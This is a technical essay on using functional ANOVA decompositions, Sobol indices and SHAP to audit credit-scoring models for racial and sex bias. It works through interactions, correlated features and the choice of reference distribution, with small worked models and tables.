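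This link also means that estimating the total index of a two-valued sensitive attribute takes little computation. The auditor scores each applicant twice, once with each value, without computing the million components. The total index also includes interactions of every order. For example, if f is the product of three independent features that are each +1 or −1, all the main effects and two-way interactions are zero, and drawing separate curves for men and women would reveal nothing, but the total index of each feature is 1.

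A zero total index means the model does not depend on the feature. A small one is harder to interpret because the index is a share of the variance, and most of that variance may come from other features. With a = 0, b = 10 and c = 1, the total index of A is 1/101, or about 1%, but flipping A still changes every score by 2 points.

This matters for the proposal in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* that operators could fix or drop a sensitive input with a small enough share. Sobol′ showed that the mean squared error from fixing inputs, as a share of V, is never below their total index, and that for a randomly chosen fixed value it is less than three times that index at least half the time. (In the small model it is always exactly twice the index.) But this error is an average over the whole population. Suppose the scores have a variance of 100, and flipping A moves the scores of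 one applicant in a hundred by 20 points and leaves everyone else's alone. The total index is again only 1%. The size of the flips in points, including the largest, belongs in an audit report next to the index.

### Partial dependence plots and SHAP values

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) confirm in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* that a partial dependence plot for one feature shows f₀ plus that feature's main effect. If age is the first feature, the plot's height at age 50 is m₁(50). For f = AZ, the plot for A is a flat line at zero.

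The plot is an average of individual curves, which Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) describe as individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. Each curve takes a single person and varies one feature while leaving the rest alone, much as a flip test does for a feature with two values. The researchers warn that when a model has learned a bias that depends on an interaction, individual curves may show it while the average does not.

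Bicycle rentals provide an example of an almost pure interaction. Hiabu and colleagues trained a model to predict rentals from the hour, the temperature, whether the date was a working day, and other features. Working day had no visible main effect, but it interacted strongly with the hour because people rented more bikes in the morning and fewer around noon and at night on working days. If the feature had been "female" instead of "working day", the main-effect plot would have wrongly suggested that the model didn't rely on it.

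Herbinger and colleagues also describe Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, which measures the share of the variance due to a feature's interactions with all other features. When features are independent, its square equals the total index minus the first-order index. They note that there is no agreed threshold for a high H-statistic.

SHAP includes interactions, but only in part. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the prediction that each feature brings. Features not yet added vary over the population. With two features there are only two orders. If A comes first, it moves the prediction from f₀ to the average for that value of A, so its contribution is its main effect. If A comes second, it moves the prediction from the average for that value of Z to the full prediction, so its contribution is its main effect plus the whole interaction.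 The average of the two is

SHAP value of A = main effect of A + ½ × interaction of A and Z = aA + ½cAZ

Hiabu and colleagues prove that, in the common "interventional" version of SHAP, a feature's SHAP value equals its main effect plus half of every two-way interaction it belongs to, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on.

For f = AZ, the SHAP value of A is +½ or −½. Flipping A changes the score by 2 but changes the SHAP value of A by only 1. The rest of the change is attributed to Z, even though the applicant's address is the same. The average absolute SHAP value of A is ½, so it at least shows that the model relies on A, whereas a main-effect plot for A is flat at zero. Splitting the gap between groups into SHAP values would not reveal this reliance, because the values average to zero within each group.

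The main effect and the half-interaction can also cancel for particular people. Hiabu and colleagues illustrate this with the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, which is the small model with a = b = 1 and c = 2. The SHAP value of A is A + AZ:

| Applicant | Score | SHAP value of A | Score after flipping A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = +1, Z = +1 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| A = −1, Z = +1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| A = +1, Z = −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
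| A = −1, Z = −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Everyone in the Z = −1 half of the city has a SHAP value of zero for race, although changing their race would change each of their scores by 2 points. A lender that used SHAP to explain why it refused the third applicant would not list race, even though the same applicant with A = −1 would have scored 2 points more.

Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each component before adding the shares, so that a main effect and an interaction can't cancel. In this example, that raises the importance of A from 1 to 2. They concede that the measure lacks the kind of theoretical justification that the usual additive measures have. It also gives no information about individual applicants, for whom the flip test is simpler anyway.

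Shapley's rule can divide the variance as well as single predictions. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, state that when features are independent, each receives its own variance component plus an equal share of the component for every interaction it takes part in. The result lies between the first-order index and the total index. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, treat measures of these three types as increasingly influenced by interactions. For A in the model f = AZ, the first-order index is 0, the Shapley share is ½ and the total index is 1. For f = A + Z + 2AZ, they are about 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83. Under independence, a Shapley share of zero still rules out any use of the feature, because no variance component can be negative. But the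 total index is better for an audit that asks how much of the model involves race rather than how to divide the credit.

### When both features are sensitive

The same arithmetic applies when Z is a second sensitive attribute instead of an address. In the résumé experiment with OpenAI's GPT, being Black was a disadvantage for men and a slight advantage for women. With equal weight on the four groups, the main effects are about ±0.28 points for race and ±1.13 for sex, and the interaction is about ±0.43. Race accounts for 5% of the variance between the four group averages by itself (its first-order index) and 17% with its interaction with sex included (its total index), so most of its effect depends on sex.

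The extreme case is the product model f = S₁ × S₂ from Bénesse and colleagues. S₁ and S₂ are independent attributes, such as sex and ethnicity, each coded −1 or +1 and evenly split. Each attribute has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. An audit that compares men with women and then one ethnic group with the other will pass this model, however large the sample.

Bénesse and colleagues state that if a model is fair to S₁, meaning that the total index of S₁ is zero, then it is fair for any intersection that includes S₁. Whether this is true depends on what "fair for an intersection" means, and they use the phrase in two ways.

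They formally define an output as intersectionally fair when the index for the whole set of sensitive attributes is zero. The statement is false under that definition. For example, the model f = S₂ uses ethnicity and ignores sex, so the total index of sex is zero, but the total index of the pair is 1 because ethnicity alone decides every score. In a later remark they describe intersectional fairness as concerning only the influence of interactions between sensitive attributes, which would make the statement correct.

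A zero total index for S₁ rules out every component that contains S₁, including its interactions with S₂ and all other features. Components that contain S₂ but not S₁ may remain, so the total index of the pair then equals that of S₂. To clear a pair of attributes under independence, an auditor needs a zero total index for each attribute or, equivalently, for the pair as a group.

### Removing the components that contain a protected feature

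Hiabu and colleagues propose decomposing a model into components and removing every component that contains a protected feature. In the small model, this deletes aA and cAZ and leaves bZ. Deleting only the main effect of A would leave the interaction in place, and it would not change f = AZ, which has no main effect of A.

Removing the components gives the same result as averaging the model over the protected feature. When both values of A are equally common, the new model is

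new score = ½ f(+1, Z) + ½ f(−1, Z)

A lender can remove any model's dependence on A by scoring each applicant with both values of A and averaging the two scores. The new model passes the flip test, and A has a total index of zero. Computing the separate components exactly is much harder, and Hiabu and colleagues do it only for models built from shallow decision trees or similar small pieces.

The more common remedy is to drop the protected feature and retrain. Hiabu and colleagues compared the two on simulated salaries. Men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30. Each hour was worth one unit of pay, and men received an extra 20 units for being men. About 10 units of the expected gap therefore came from hours and 20 from sex itself. They also ran the comparison on the Adult data, where the model predicts the chance of a high income:

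| Median difference between men and women | Full model | Retrained without sex | Components with sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated salaries | 29.79 | 29.79 | 10.57 |
| Adult data | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Retraining achieved nothing in the simulation because hours predicted sex so well that the new model used hours to reproduce both effects. Removing the components took out the 20 units and left the 10 that came from hours. On the Adult data, removing the components had a much smaller advantage over retraining.

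Sex and hours are correlated in both datasets, so the argument for the method relies on a causal assumption rather than on independence. The assumption is that the protected feature may influence the other features and the outcome, that none of these influence the protected feature, and that no unmeasured factor affects both the other features and the outcome. If this holds, averaging over sex estimates what people would earn on average if we intervened to set their hours. Hiabu and colleagues think this structure may be realistic in many fairness problems, but accept that the true causal structure is generally unknown, as it is for the Adult data.

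The method also assumes that the remaining influence is acceptable. They say in the abstract that it reduces "direct and indirect bias", but the only indirect bias it removes is the extra weight a retrained model gives to hours as a stand-in for sex. The gap due to hours themselves remains, and they describe it as wanted in the simulation. Someone bringing a disparate-impact claim might disagree. The model f = 5Z has no component with A, so the method would remove nothing and leave its six-point gap at r = 0.6 unchanged.

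Finally, the method can only remove a protected feature that the model was trained on. If a developer trains without race and the model learns to use postcodes in its place, the decomposition has no race component to delete. The developer would have to train on race first, and most US lenders outside the mortgage market do not have that information.

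## Computing main effects when features are correlated

When features are correlated, the procedure for independent features gives wrong answers even for very simple models. Owen and Prieur show this with two normally distributed features that each have a mean of zero and a variance of one, with a correlation of r between them. The model just adds them up:

f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

The procedure starts by fixing x₁ and averaging the predictions. Among people with a given x₁, the average x₂ is now rx₁ instead of zero, so the results are

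effect of x₁ = (b₁ + b₂r)x₁

effect of x₂ = (b₂ + b₁r)x₂

interaction = −b₂rx₁ − b₁rx₂

The model has no interaction. An interaction term appears here only because the two main effects count the overlap between the features twice, and the term cancels the excess. Suppose b₁ = 0, b₂ = 1 and r = 0.6, so that the model is x₂. Then the main effect of x₁ is 0.6x₁, and the "interaction" is −0.6x₁, which doesn't contain x₂. If x₁ were age, the auditor would see a rising curve for age even though the model doesn't use it.

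This problem gets worse with more features. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) gives an example function of six normally distributed features, where every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The function uses only four of them, but conditional averaging produces a non-zero component for every group of features, including groups that contain the two unused features.

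An auditor could average over an artificial population with independent features, but the choice of population also affects the results. The generalized decomposition uses the real population and changes the constraint on the component functions.

### Hierarchical orthogonality

Ferrere and colleagues trace the new constraint to work by Stone in 1994 and credit Huang (1998) with making it explicit. In 2007 Hooker turned it into an optimization problem. For each set S of features, choose a component g_S that depends only on those features, so as to minimize

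average over the population of (Σ g_S − f)²

subject to hierarchical orthogonality: each component must be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its own features. The interaction of A and Z, for example, must be uncorrelated with anything you can compute from A alone or from Z alone. Every component except the constant must also average to zero.

If every set of features has a component, the sum can match f exactly, with zero squared error, so the constraint alone determines the components. The squared error also matters when an auditor leaves out the higher-order interactions, as most practical methods do.

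Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, state the constraint in a form that is easier to check. When all but one of a component's features are fixed, the component must average to zero among the people who have those fixed values. The same rule applies to independent features, but when features are correlated, the average for one racial group is taken over the addresses where members of that group live.

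To see why the answer is unique for two features, suppose there were two valid decompositions and subtract one from the other. The differences satisfy

d₀ + d₁(x₁) + d₂(x₂) + d₁₂(x₁, x₂) = 0

for everyone. Multiply by d₁₂ and average. The constraint removes the products of d₁₂ with the other three terms, which leaves the average of d₁₂² equal to zero, so d₁₂ is zero. Averaging what remains shows that d₀ is zero as well. That leaves d₁(x₁) = −d₂(x₂) for every person. If both features have two values and all four combinations occur, some people share a value of x₁ but differ in x₂, so d₂ must be the same at both values of x₂. A constant that averages to zero is zero, and d₁ then vanishes too.

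The constraint does not make the main effects of A and Z uncorrelated, because neither feature is a subset of the other. Requiring them to be uncorrelated would be wrong, since the obvious main effects in the model f = A + Z are A and Z themselves, which are correlated.

*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that the old formula based on conditional averages gives the generalized decomposition only when all features are independent.

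### The small model with correlation

In the small model f = aA + bZ + cAZ, both features take the values −1 and +1 equally often. Among people with a given A, the average of Z is rA and the average of AZ is r, since A² = 1. Their average prediction is therefore cr + (a + br)A. The overall average is cr, so

conditional main effect of A = (a + br)A

and the conditional main effect of Z is (b + ar)Z.

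Any function of A that averages to zero is a multiple of A, so write the generalized main effects as uA and vZ. Now fix A and average both sides of the decomposition. The interaction disappears and vZ becomes vrA. Doing the same with Z fixed gives a second equation:

u + rv = a + br

v + ru = b + ar

Multiply the second equation by r and subtract it from the first. This leaves (1 − r²)u = (1 − r²)a, so u = a unless r is 1 or −1, and v = b follows. The interaction is whatever remains:

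f = cr + aA + bZ + c(AZ − r)

The generalized main effect of A is aA, the points that the model adds or subtracts for race itself. The conditional main effect also includes brA, which race picks up from address, and the gap between the groups' average scores is exactly twice a + br. Four models at r = 0.6 show how far apart the two can be:

| Model | Generalized main effect of A | Conditional main effect of A | Change in score from flipping A |
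|---|---|---|---|
| 5A | 5A | 5A | 10 points |
| 5Z | 0 | 3A | none |
| −3A + 5Z | −3A | 0 | 6 points |
| AZ | 0 | 0 | 2 points |

An auditor looking for direct use of race needs the generalized main effect, and one measuring a gap in outcomes needs the conditional one. An auditor who used the conditional effect to look for direct use would wrongly accuse the lender whose model is 5Z and wrongly clear the lender whose model takes three points from every member of a group. Neither effect detects f = AZ, so the auditor also has to examine the interaction.

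Correlation can make that interaction look smaller than it is. When r = 0.6 and c = 1, the interaction equals 0.4 for the 80% of applicants whose A and Z have the same sign and −1.6 for the rest. Its variance is c²(1 − r²), which falls from 1 with independent features to 0.64 at r = 0.6 and 0.19 at r = 0.9. Flipping A still moves every score by 2 points in all three cases.

### Groups of unequal size

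The neat result for the small model depends on each feature having two equally common values. Suppose instead that only 20% of applicants have A = +1 and 30% have Z = +1, and the model is again f = AZ:

| Applicant | Share | Score | Constant | Main effect of A | Main effect of Z | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = +1, Z = +1 | 10% | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| A = +1, Z = −1 | 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
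| A = −1, Z = +1 | 20% | −1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.7 | −0.75 |
| A = −1, Z = −1 | 60% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The interaction averages to zero within each value of A and within each value of Z, as the constraint requires. But both features now have main effects, even though the formula is a pure product.

The main effect of A is 0.25 points lower for the minority than for the majority. A flip test that changes A from −1 to +1 for every applicant raises the score by 2 for the 30% with Z = +1 and lowers it by 2 for the other 70%, an average change of −0.8. The groups' average scores differ by −0.5. All three figures are correct but weight the two addresses differently. The generalized main effect gives extra weight to addresses where both groups are well represented, so an auditor should not present it as the average result of a flip test unless the features are balanced or the model has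 no interactions.

Features with more than two values can cause the same problem even when their distribution is symmetric. For the product of two normal features with correlation ρ, Bénard derives a main effect of ρ(x² − 1)/(1 + ρ²) for each. When ρ is 0.5, the main effect is 0.4(x² − 1), or 1.2 for someone two standard deviations from the mean. Someone with an extreme value of one feature tends to have the same sign on the other, so one feature alone partly predicts the product.

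### When the decomposition exists

The generalized decomposition needs some variation that the features don't share. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere et al.) adopts the strictest of the usual conditions, which applies to continuous features. The features must fill a box, and their joint density must stay between two positive constants everywhere inside it.

Chastaing and colleagues set a weaker condition. For every split of the features into two blocks, the joint density must be at least some fixed positive fraction M of the density the blocks would have if they were independent. In the small model with r positive, the rarest combination has a share of (1 − r)/4, compared with 1/4 under independence, so M can be 1 − r and the condition holds for any r below 1.

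The condition fails if the data have a hole, meaning a combination of values that never occurs although each value occurs separately. One example is German credit data with no single women borrowing to buy a car. Owen and Prieur object that holes are common in practice. They add that the condition also fails for normally distributed features with any correlation, and conclude that the decomposition is unavailable for such features.

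That conclusion is too strong. The condition from Chastaing and colleagues guarantees a decomposition, but a decomposition can exist without it. Il Idrissi and colleagues replace it with two weaker requirements:

- No group of features may exactly determine another group that it doesn't contain.
- The dependence must not be degenerate. To check this, take the strongest correlation between any function of one group and any function of another, after removing what the groups share. Put the negatives of these correlations into a matrix with ones on the diagonal. The matrix must be positive definite.

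For two normal features with correlation r, the strongest such correlation is |r|, so the condition holds whenever |r| < 1. The generalized decomposition of b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ then has main effects b₁x₁ and b₂x₂, without the spurious interaction.

Two yes-or-no features with one missing combination also pass, but their interaction is always zero because a constant and two main effects can reproduce any three scores. The decomposition therefore contains no information about how the model would treat applicants with the missing combination. With many features, the second requirement is hard to verify because the matrix has a row for every subset of features.

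*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) constructs a decomposition for categorical features under any distribution, but guarantees that it is unique only when every combination of categories occurs. Real datasets rarely meet this condition. Twenty yes-or-no features have over a million combinations, so a dataset of 50,000 applicants must lack most of them. In such a dataset, a few features may also uniquely identify each applicant and so determine all the other features, which violates the first requirement from Il Idrissi and colleagues as well.

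The same difficulty appears gradually in the small model as r approaches 1. The share of applicants whose A and Z differ is (1 − r)/2. With r = 0.98 and 1,000 applicants, that is ten people, and only their scores can distinguish f = A from f = Z. When r = 1, there are no such applicants, so the last step of the uniqueness proof fails, and you can move any amount from the main effect of A to that of Z without changing anyone's score. Ferrere and colleagues show this with two identical yes-or-no features and call the split between them an arbitrary choice.

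An auditor who can query the model can still determine a and b by inventing applicants whose A and Z differ and scoring them. But no one in the population has those combinations of A and Z.

### Variance shares that can be negative

Because main effects can now be correlated, the variance of the predictions includes covariances. In the small model it is

V = a² + b² + 2abr + c²(1 − r²)

Chastaing and colleagues define the share of a component as its variance plus its covariances with the other components, divided by V. (Hierarchical orthogonality makes some of these covariances zero.) The shares always add up to 1. For the main effect of A,

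share of A = (a² + abr) / V

If f = A − 0.5Z and r = 0.9, then V = 1 + 0.25 − 0.9 = 0.35. The share of A is (1 − 0.45)/0.35, or about 1.57, and the share of Z is (0.25 − 0.45)/0.35, or about −0.57.

A model can make substantial use of a feature whose share is negative. Dropping Z from the formula would almost triple the variance, from 0.35 to 1, because Z offsets much of the effect of A. Negative shares also make rankings awkward, as Owen and Prieur point out, because a feature that the model ignores has a share of zero and so ranks above a feature like Z. Shapley effects avoid negative values, though they raise other questions about proxies.

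The sign of the share does carry some information. The numerator a² + abr equals a(a + br), which is the coefficient of the generalized main effect times that of the conditional one, so the share is negative when the two coefficients have opposite signs. In the example, the model subtracts points for Z = +1, but people with Z = +1 still have higher average scores because most of them also have A = +1.

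The share is zero when either coefficient is zero, so a zero share does not show that the model ignores race. In the model −3A + 5Z with r = 0.6, race (A) has a share of zero, even though flipping it changes every score by six points.

Il Idrissi and colleagues report the two parts of the numerator separately. The structural part is the component's own variance, and the correlative part is the sum of its covariances:

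| Component of A − 0.5Z, r = 0.9 | Structural part | Correlative part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.86 | −1.29 | 1.57 |
| −0.5Z | 0.71 | −1.29 | −0.57 |

*As multiples of V, rounded.*

The structural part is the right one to use in an audit of direct use, because in the small model it is zero for a main effect only when the coefficient is zero. It is best to multiply it by V to convert it back to squared points, because a small V inflates all these figures.

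They also propose a measure of dependence effects, which in the small model is the variance of brA, the part of A's conditional main effect that comes from Z. They state that these effects are all zero only when the features are independent, but f = AZ is a counterexample because its dependence effects are all zero for any r. Dependence effects of zero therefore don't show that race and address are unrelated.

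### An exact method for categorical features

For years the generalized decomposition was mainly a theoretical tool. Chastaing and colleagues estimated it only for features that fall into independent pairs, and Bénard notes that Lengerich and colleagues' algorithm requires the full distribution of the features. Three newer methods need only a data sample and either the model's predictions or, in one case, its internal structure.

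For categorical features, Ferrere and colleagues build the components from functions that satisfy the constraint automatically when every combination occurs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the share of people with each combination of categories.
2. For each set of features, build functions that equal +1, −1 or 0 divided by the share of people with those values. For two features coded −1 and +1, the interaction function is AZ divided by the share of people with that A and Z.
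3. Average the product of each pair of functions, and of each function with the model's predictions. These averages form a system of linear equations.
4. Solve for the coefficients, and add up the functions that belong to the same set of features.

In the example with unequal groups, the interaction function takes the values 10, −10, −5 and 1.67. Multiplying these by a coefficient of 0.15 gives the interaction column of that table. The method works because dividing by the shares makes each combination contribute exactly +1 or −1 to an average, so the contributions cancel.

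The exact version has one equation for each combination of feature values, and the practical limit on ordinary hardware is about 10,000 combinations. The calculation took half a second for a dataset with 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds for one with 12,960.

For larger problems, Ferrere and colleagues consider the functions in order, starting with main effects, then pairs, and so on. They keep a function only if the ones already kept cannot reproduce it, and they stop when they have enough functions to match all the observed combinations or reach a preset limit. On a mushroom dataset with 22 features, 86 main-effect functions reproduced the classifier's predictions almost perfectly in 0.3 seconds. But for a model that classifies poker hands, main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance, so even accurate main-effect plots would have left out nearly everything the model does.

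This search has a weakness that matters a great deal for bias audits: the order of the columns can decide which feature gets the credit. In one of their tests, the third feature is an exact copy of the second and the model is

f = sign(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃)

The algorithm reaches x₂ first and assigns it the combined effect, leaving nothing for x₃. If x₃ were race and x₂ a perfect proxy, race would get no component, although the formula uses it. Listing race first would reverse the result. An auditor should run the search with the sensitive attribute both first and last, and treat any large change as a sign that the data can't separate the attribute from its proxies.

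Hierarchical orthogonality can fail when some combinations of feature values never occur. Ferrere and colleagues state that their components satisfy it whatever combinations occur, but their own example with three of the four combinations contradicts this. The interaction function there contributes +1 once and −1 twice, so in a group with only one combination it averages −1 instead of zero. The search discards the function in that example because the main effects already suffice, but with three or more categories it can keep a function that has the same defect. Checking directly that each interaction averages to zero within each group, before interpreting the main effects, would reveal the problem.

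### Regression for continuous features

In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues replace the +1s and −1s with polynomials and the shares with densities. The auditor needs a sample of people and the model's prediction for each:

1. Standardize every feature and squeeze it into the range from −1 to 1.
2. Estimate the density of each feature, and of each pair if the analysis includes pairwise interactions. Replace any estimate below a small floor, typically 0.01, with the floor.
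3. For each feature or pair, compute a series of polynomials for every person and divide them by the estimated density. Each polynomial becomes a column in a regression.
4. Use least-angle regression, a method for selecting variables, to choose the useful columns.
5. Fit the predictions to the chosen columns by ordinary least squares, add up the terms for each feature or pair, and shift each component so that it averages to zero.

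The number of columns grows quickly with the order of interaction. With 20 features and polynomials up to degree five, there are 101 columns for the constant and main effects, 4,851 when pairs are added, and 147,351 when triples are added too. The researchers stop at pairs. Across six real datasets and several kinds of model, the fitted components explained between 85% and 100% of the variance in the predictions. For the Adult data, main effects alone explained 90% to 94%.

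That still leaves room for a rule that affects few people. Leaving out interactions can also distort the main effects. Suppose the model is f = x₂x₃, where both features are −1 or +1, and race A, coded the same way, equals the product for 80% of applicants but is unrelated to either feature alone. The full generalized decomposition gives race no component. A regression with main effects only gives it 0.6A, because race is the best available substitute for the missing interaction. The categorical method can have the same problem if its search stops after the main effects. It makes sense to refit with pairwise interactions and check whether the main effect of race changes.

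Ferrere and colleagues present their estimator as a proof of concept. They have not worked out how errors in the estimated densities affect the components or how quickly the estimates converge, so an auditor has no formula for a margin of error. Rerunning the whole procedure on resampled data would at least show how much the curves vary. The density floor also makes results for rare kinds of people depend partly on a number chosen for convenience.

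The theory covers only continuous features, but race and sex are categorical, and most audit data contain both types. Dividing continuous features such as income and age into bands and using the categorical method would avoid this mismatch, but it would lose some detail and create many more combinations of categories.

### Using the structure of tree ensembles

Many credit models are tree ensembles, which add up the predictions of a large number of decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether their income is above $50,000, and gives everyone who ends up in the same place the same score. Bénard's TreeHFD algorithm uses this structure to avoid estimating densities. It treats each tree separately:

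1. Collect the values at which the tree splits each feature, and cut the feature into intervals there. A tree that splits age at 30 and 45 produces three age intervals.
2. Assign an unknown number to each interval of each feature in the tree. Do the same for each rectangle formed by two features that appear on the same path through the tree.
3. Require that each person's numbers add up to the tree's prediction, and that every component averages to zero among the people in each interval of its other feature.
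4. Solve these equations by least squares.

Adding the results across all trees gives the components of the whole model. Running time grows linearly with the number of people but exponentially with tree depth. Computing the components for an ensemble of 100 shallow trees with 5,000 people took less than a minute.

Bénard tested TreeHFD on simulated data with known components and compared it with TreeSHAP, the standard SHAP method for trees. For the two interactions in the simulation, the mean squared error was 0.04 with TreeHFD, compared with 0.35 and 0.27 with TreeSHAP. TreeSHAP isn't designed to estimate the generalized decomposition, so these errors don't measure its quality as a SHAP method, but they do show the risk of reading its output as functional ANOVA main effects. On California house prices, TreeSHAP attributed 16% of the variance to the interaction between longitude and latitude,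 while TreeHFD attributed only 4% to it and assigned much of the difference to the main effects.

On nine real datasets, the TreeHFD components reproduced all but 0.1% to 3% of the variance in the predictions. The constraint holds exactly for each tree but only approximately for the ensemble. The largest correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects was 0.07.

The algorithm's main weakness is its running time on deep trees. Random forests usually have deep trees, so Bénard cuts them off at a chosen depth. In the simulation the limit was ten levels, which reduced the forest's accuracy only slightly. The components were still less accurate for the forest than for the boosted trees used in the simulation results above, which are shallower. The error was 0.15 instead of 0.02 for one main effect and 0.29 instead of 0.04 for one interaction. Bénard attributes this to forests considering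 one feature at a time when choosing each split. By default the algorithm also ignores interactions of three or more features. Some rectangles contain no people and take the value of a neighbouring one, so the curves are least reliable for unusual applicants. The auditor also needs access to the trees, which vendors of proprietary models don't always provide.

TreeHFD never assigns a component to a feature that no tree splits on, however strongly that feature correlates with the others. A non-zero component for race therefore means that at least one tree splits on race.

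## Choosing the reference distribution

A main effect belongs to a model together with a population. Take the model f = AZ, with A and Z independent and equal numbers of people with A = +1 and A = −1. If you fix A and average over everyone's address, you get A times the average of Z, so the main effect of A depends on where people live:

| Share of people with Z = +1 | Main effect of A | Change in each score from flipping A |
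|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.6A | 2 points, up or down |
| 50% | 0 | 2 points, up or down |
| 20% | −0.6A | 2 points, up or down |

A lender could use this model unchanged in three cities and find that race appears to help the group with A = +1 in one city, hurt them in another, and make no difference in the third. Each main effect would correctly describe the gap between the groups' average scores in its own city.

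The reference distribution is the set of feature values over which the auditor averages. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022; revised August 2026) describes it as "embedded in the estimand itself", the estimand being the quantity that a calculation tries to estimate. More data or computing time will give a more precise answer for the chosen reference, but neither can show that the choice was right.

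The interaction causes the problem in this example. For the model aA + bZ + cAZ, where A and Z are independent and m is the mean of Z, the main effect of A is (a + cm)A. Without an interaction, the coefficient is always a. If a = 3 and c = 1, it stays between 2 and 4 in every city, but if a = 1 and c = 3, it can range from −2 to 4.

### Four kinds of reference

The simplest reference is one baseline person. To find the effect of A, the auditor changes the baseline person's A to the applicant's value and records how much the score changes. For f = AZ, changing A from −1 to +1 adds 2 points if the baseline person has Z = +1 and subtracts 2 points if they have Z = −1. The method takes little computation and is easy to explain, but the result depends on who the baseline person is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a similar problem with integrated gradients,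 another attribution method. For the same model and input, replacing a baseline of zeros with a baseline of averages could reverse the sign of most features' attributions.

Using many baseline people does not remove this dependence. Herren and colleagues show that the SHAP values for a set of baselines are the average of the values for each one. In the city where 80% of people have Z = +1, 80% of the baselines give A a coefficient of +1 and the rest give it −1, so the average is 0.6. The average hides this disagreement, but an auditor can see it by keeping the separate results.

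Another option is to draw each feature independently, which is like shuffling each column of the dataset separately. This matches the independence assumption in the standard theory, but it produces the least realistic applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

The auditor can instead fix one feature and take all the others together from a real person, which samples them from their observed joint distribution. Fumagalli and colleagues call the result the marginal decomposition, and it underlies partial dependence plots and interventional SHAP. This reference distribution preserves the relationships among the other features but breaks their relationship with the fixed one. The 20-year-old's pension and work history now fit each other, but they may still belong to someone aged 65.

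The choice of reference distribution can determine whether a feature has a main effect. Suppose the model is f = AZW, where each feature is −1 or +1 equally often. A is independent of Z and W, which have a correlation of 0.6. If we draw Z and W independently, ZW averages zero and A has no main effect. If we draw them together from real people's data, ZW averages 0.6 and the main effect of A is 0.6A.

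The marginal decomposition could also mislead an auditor. For f = AZ with both features evenly split and a correlation of 0.6, the formula from Fumagalli and colleagues gives A a main effect of −0.6 for everyone. This constant comes from the correlation and does not mean that either group loses points relative to the other. The auditor should compare the two groups' values instead of reading either one alone.

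The last option is conditional sampling, which takes the other features only from people who share the value of the fixed one. It avoids unrealistic applicants but can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Fumagalli and colleagues demonstrate this with four normally distributed features and the function

F = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

which does not contain x₄. When every pair of features has a correlation of 0.9, the conditional main effect of x₄ is about as large as those of the other three. For someone with a value of 1 on the feature in question, it works out at 6.4 for x₄ and 6.5 for x₁.

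Conditional sampling can also hide a feature that the model uses. When Fumagalli and colleagues removed one of the four features in the same experiment, the prediction changed little because the other three almost replaced it.

| Reference | Does it create unrealistic people? | Can it credit a feature the model ignores? |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline person | Sometimes, by mixing two people's features | No |
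| Independent draws | Often, because any features may clash | No |
| Observed joint distribution | Sometimes, because the fixed feature may not fit the rest | No |
| Conditional sampling | No, if the sampling is accurate | Yes |

Herren and colleagues compared several reference distributions on the model −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃, for a person whose features all equal 1. Each feature averages zero in the three distributions not centred on that person. In the correlated population, pairwise feature correlations range from 0.5 to 0.9.

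| Reference | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ | SHAP value of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from the population | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| One baseline person | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Conditional sampling, correlated population | −0.39 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Independent draws centred on this person | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If x₁ were a sensitive attribute, an auditor could report a penalty of two points, 0.39 points or zero. The last row contains zeros because the reference people resemble the applicant, so on average there is no difference to explain. A developer could therefore make a penalty disappear by comparing each applicant only with similar people.

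### Faithful to the model or to the data?

Researchers have disagreed about whether to use marginal or conditional averages since the early days of SHAP. Its inventors defined SHAP values with conditional averages but used marginal ones as an approximation, because conditional averages are hard to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP values should be defined with marginal averages instead.

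Suppose the model is f = x₁, where x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x₂ is an exact copy of it. Conditional SHAP values divide the credit equally, giving each feature +¼ when both are 1 and −¼ when both are 0. Marginal SHAP values give x₁ all the credit. If x₂ were sex, the conditional values would give sex half the credit even though the model ignores it.

Their causal argument concerns only the program, whose inputs cause its output however the corresponding features are related in the world. Averaging over the other features without conditioning on sex describes what happens to the output when an auditor changes only the sex input. This is the best argument for being faithful to the model when the claim is that a lender uses sex directly.

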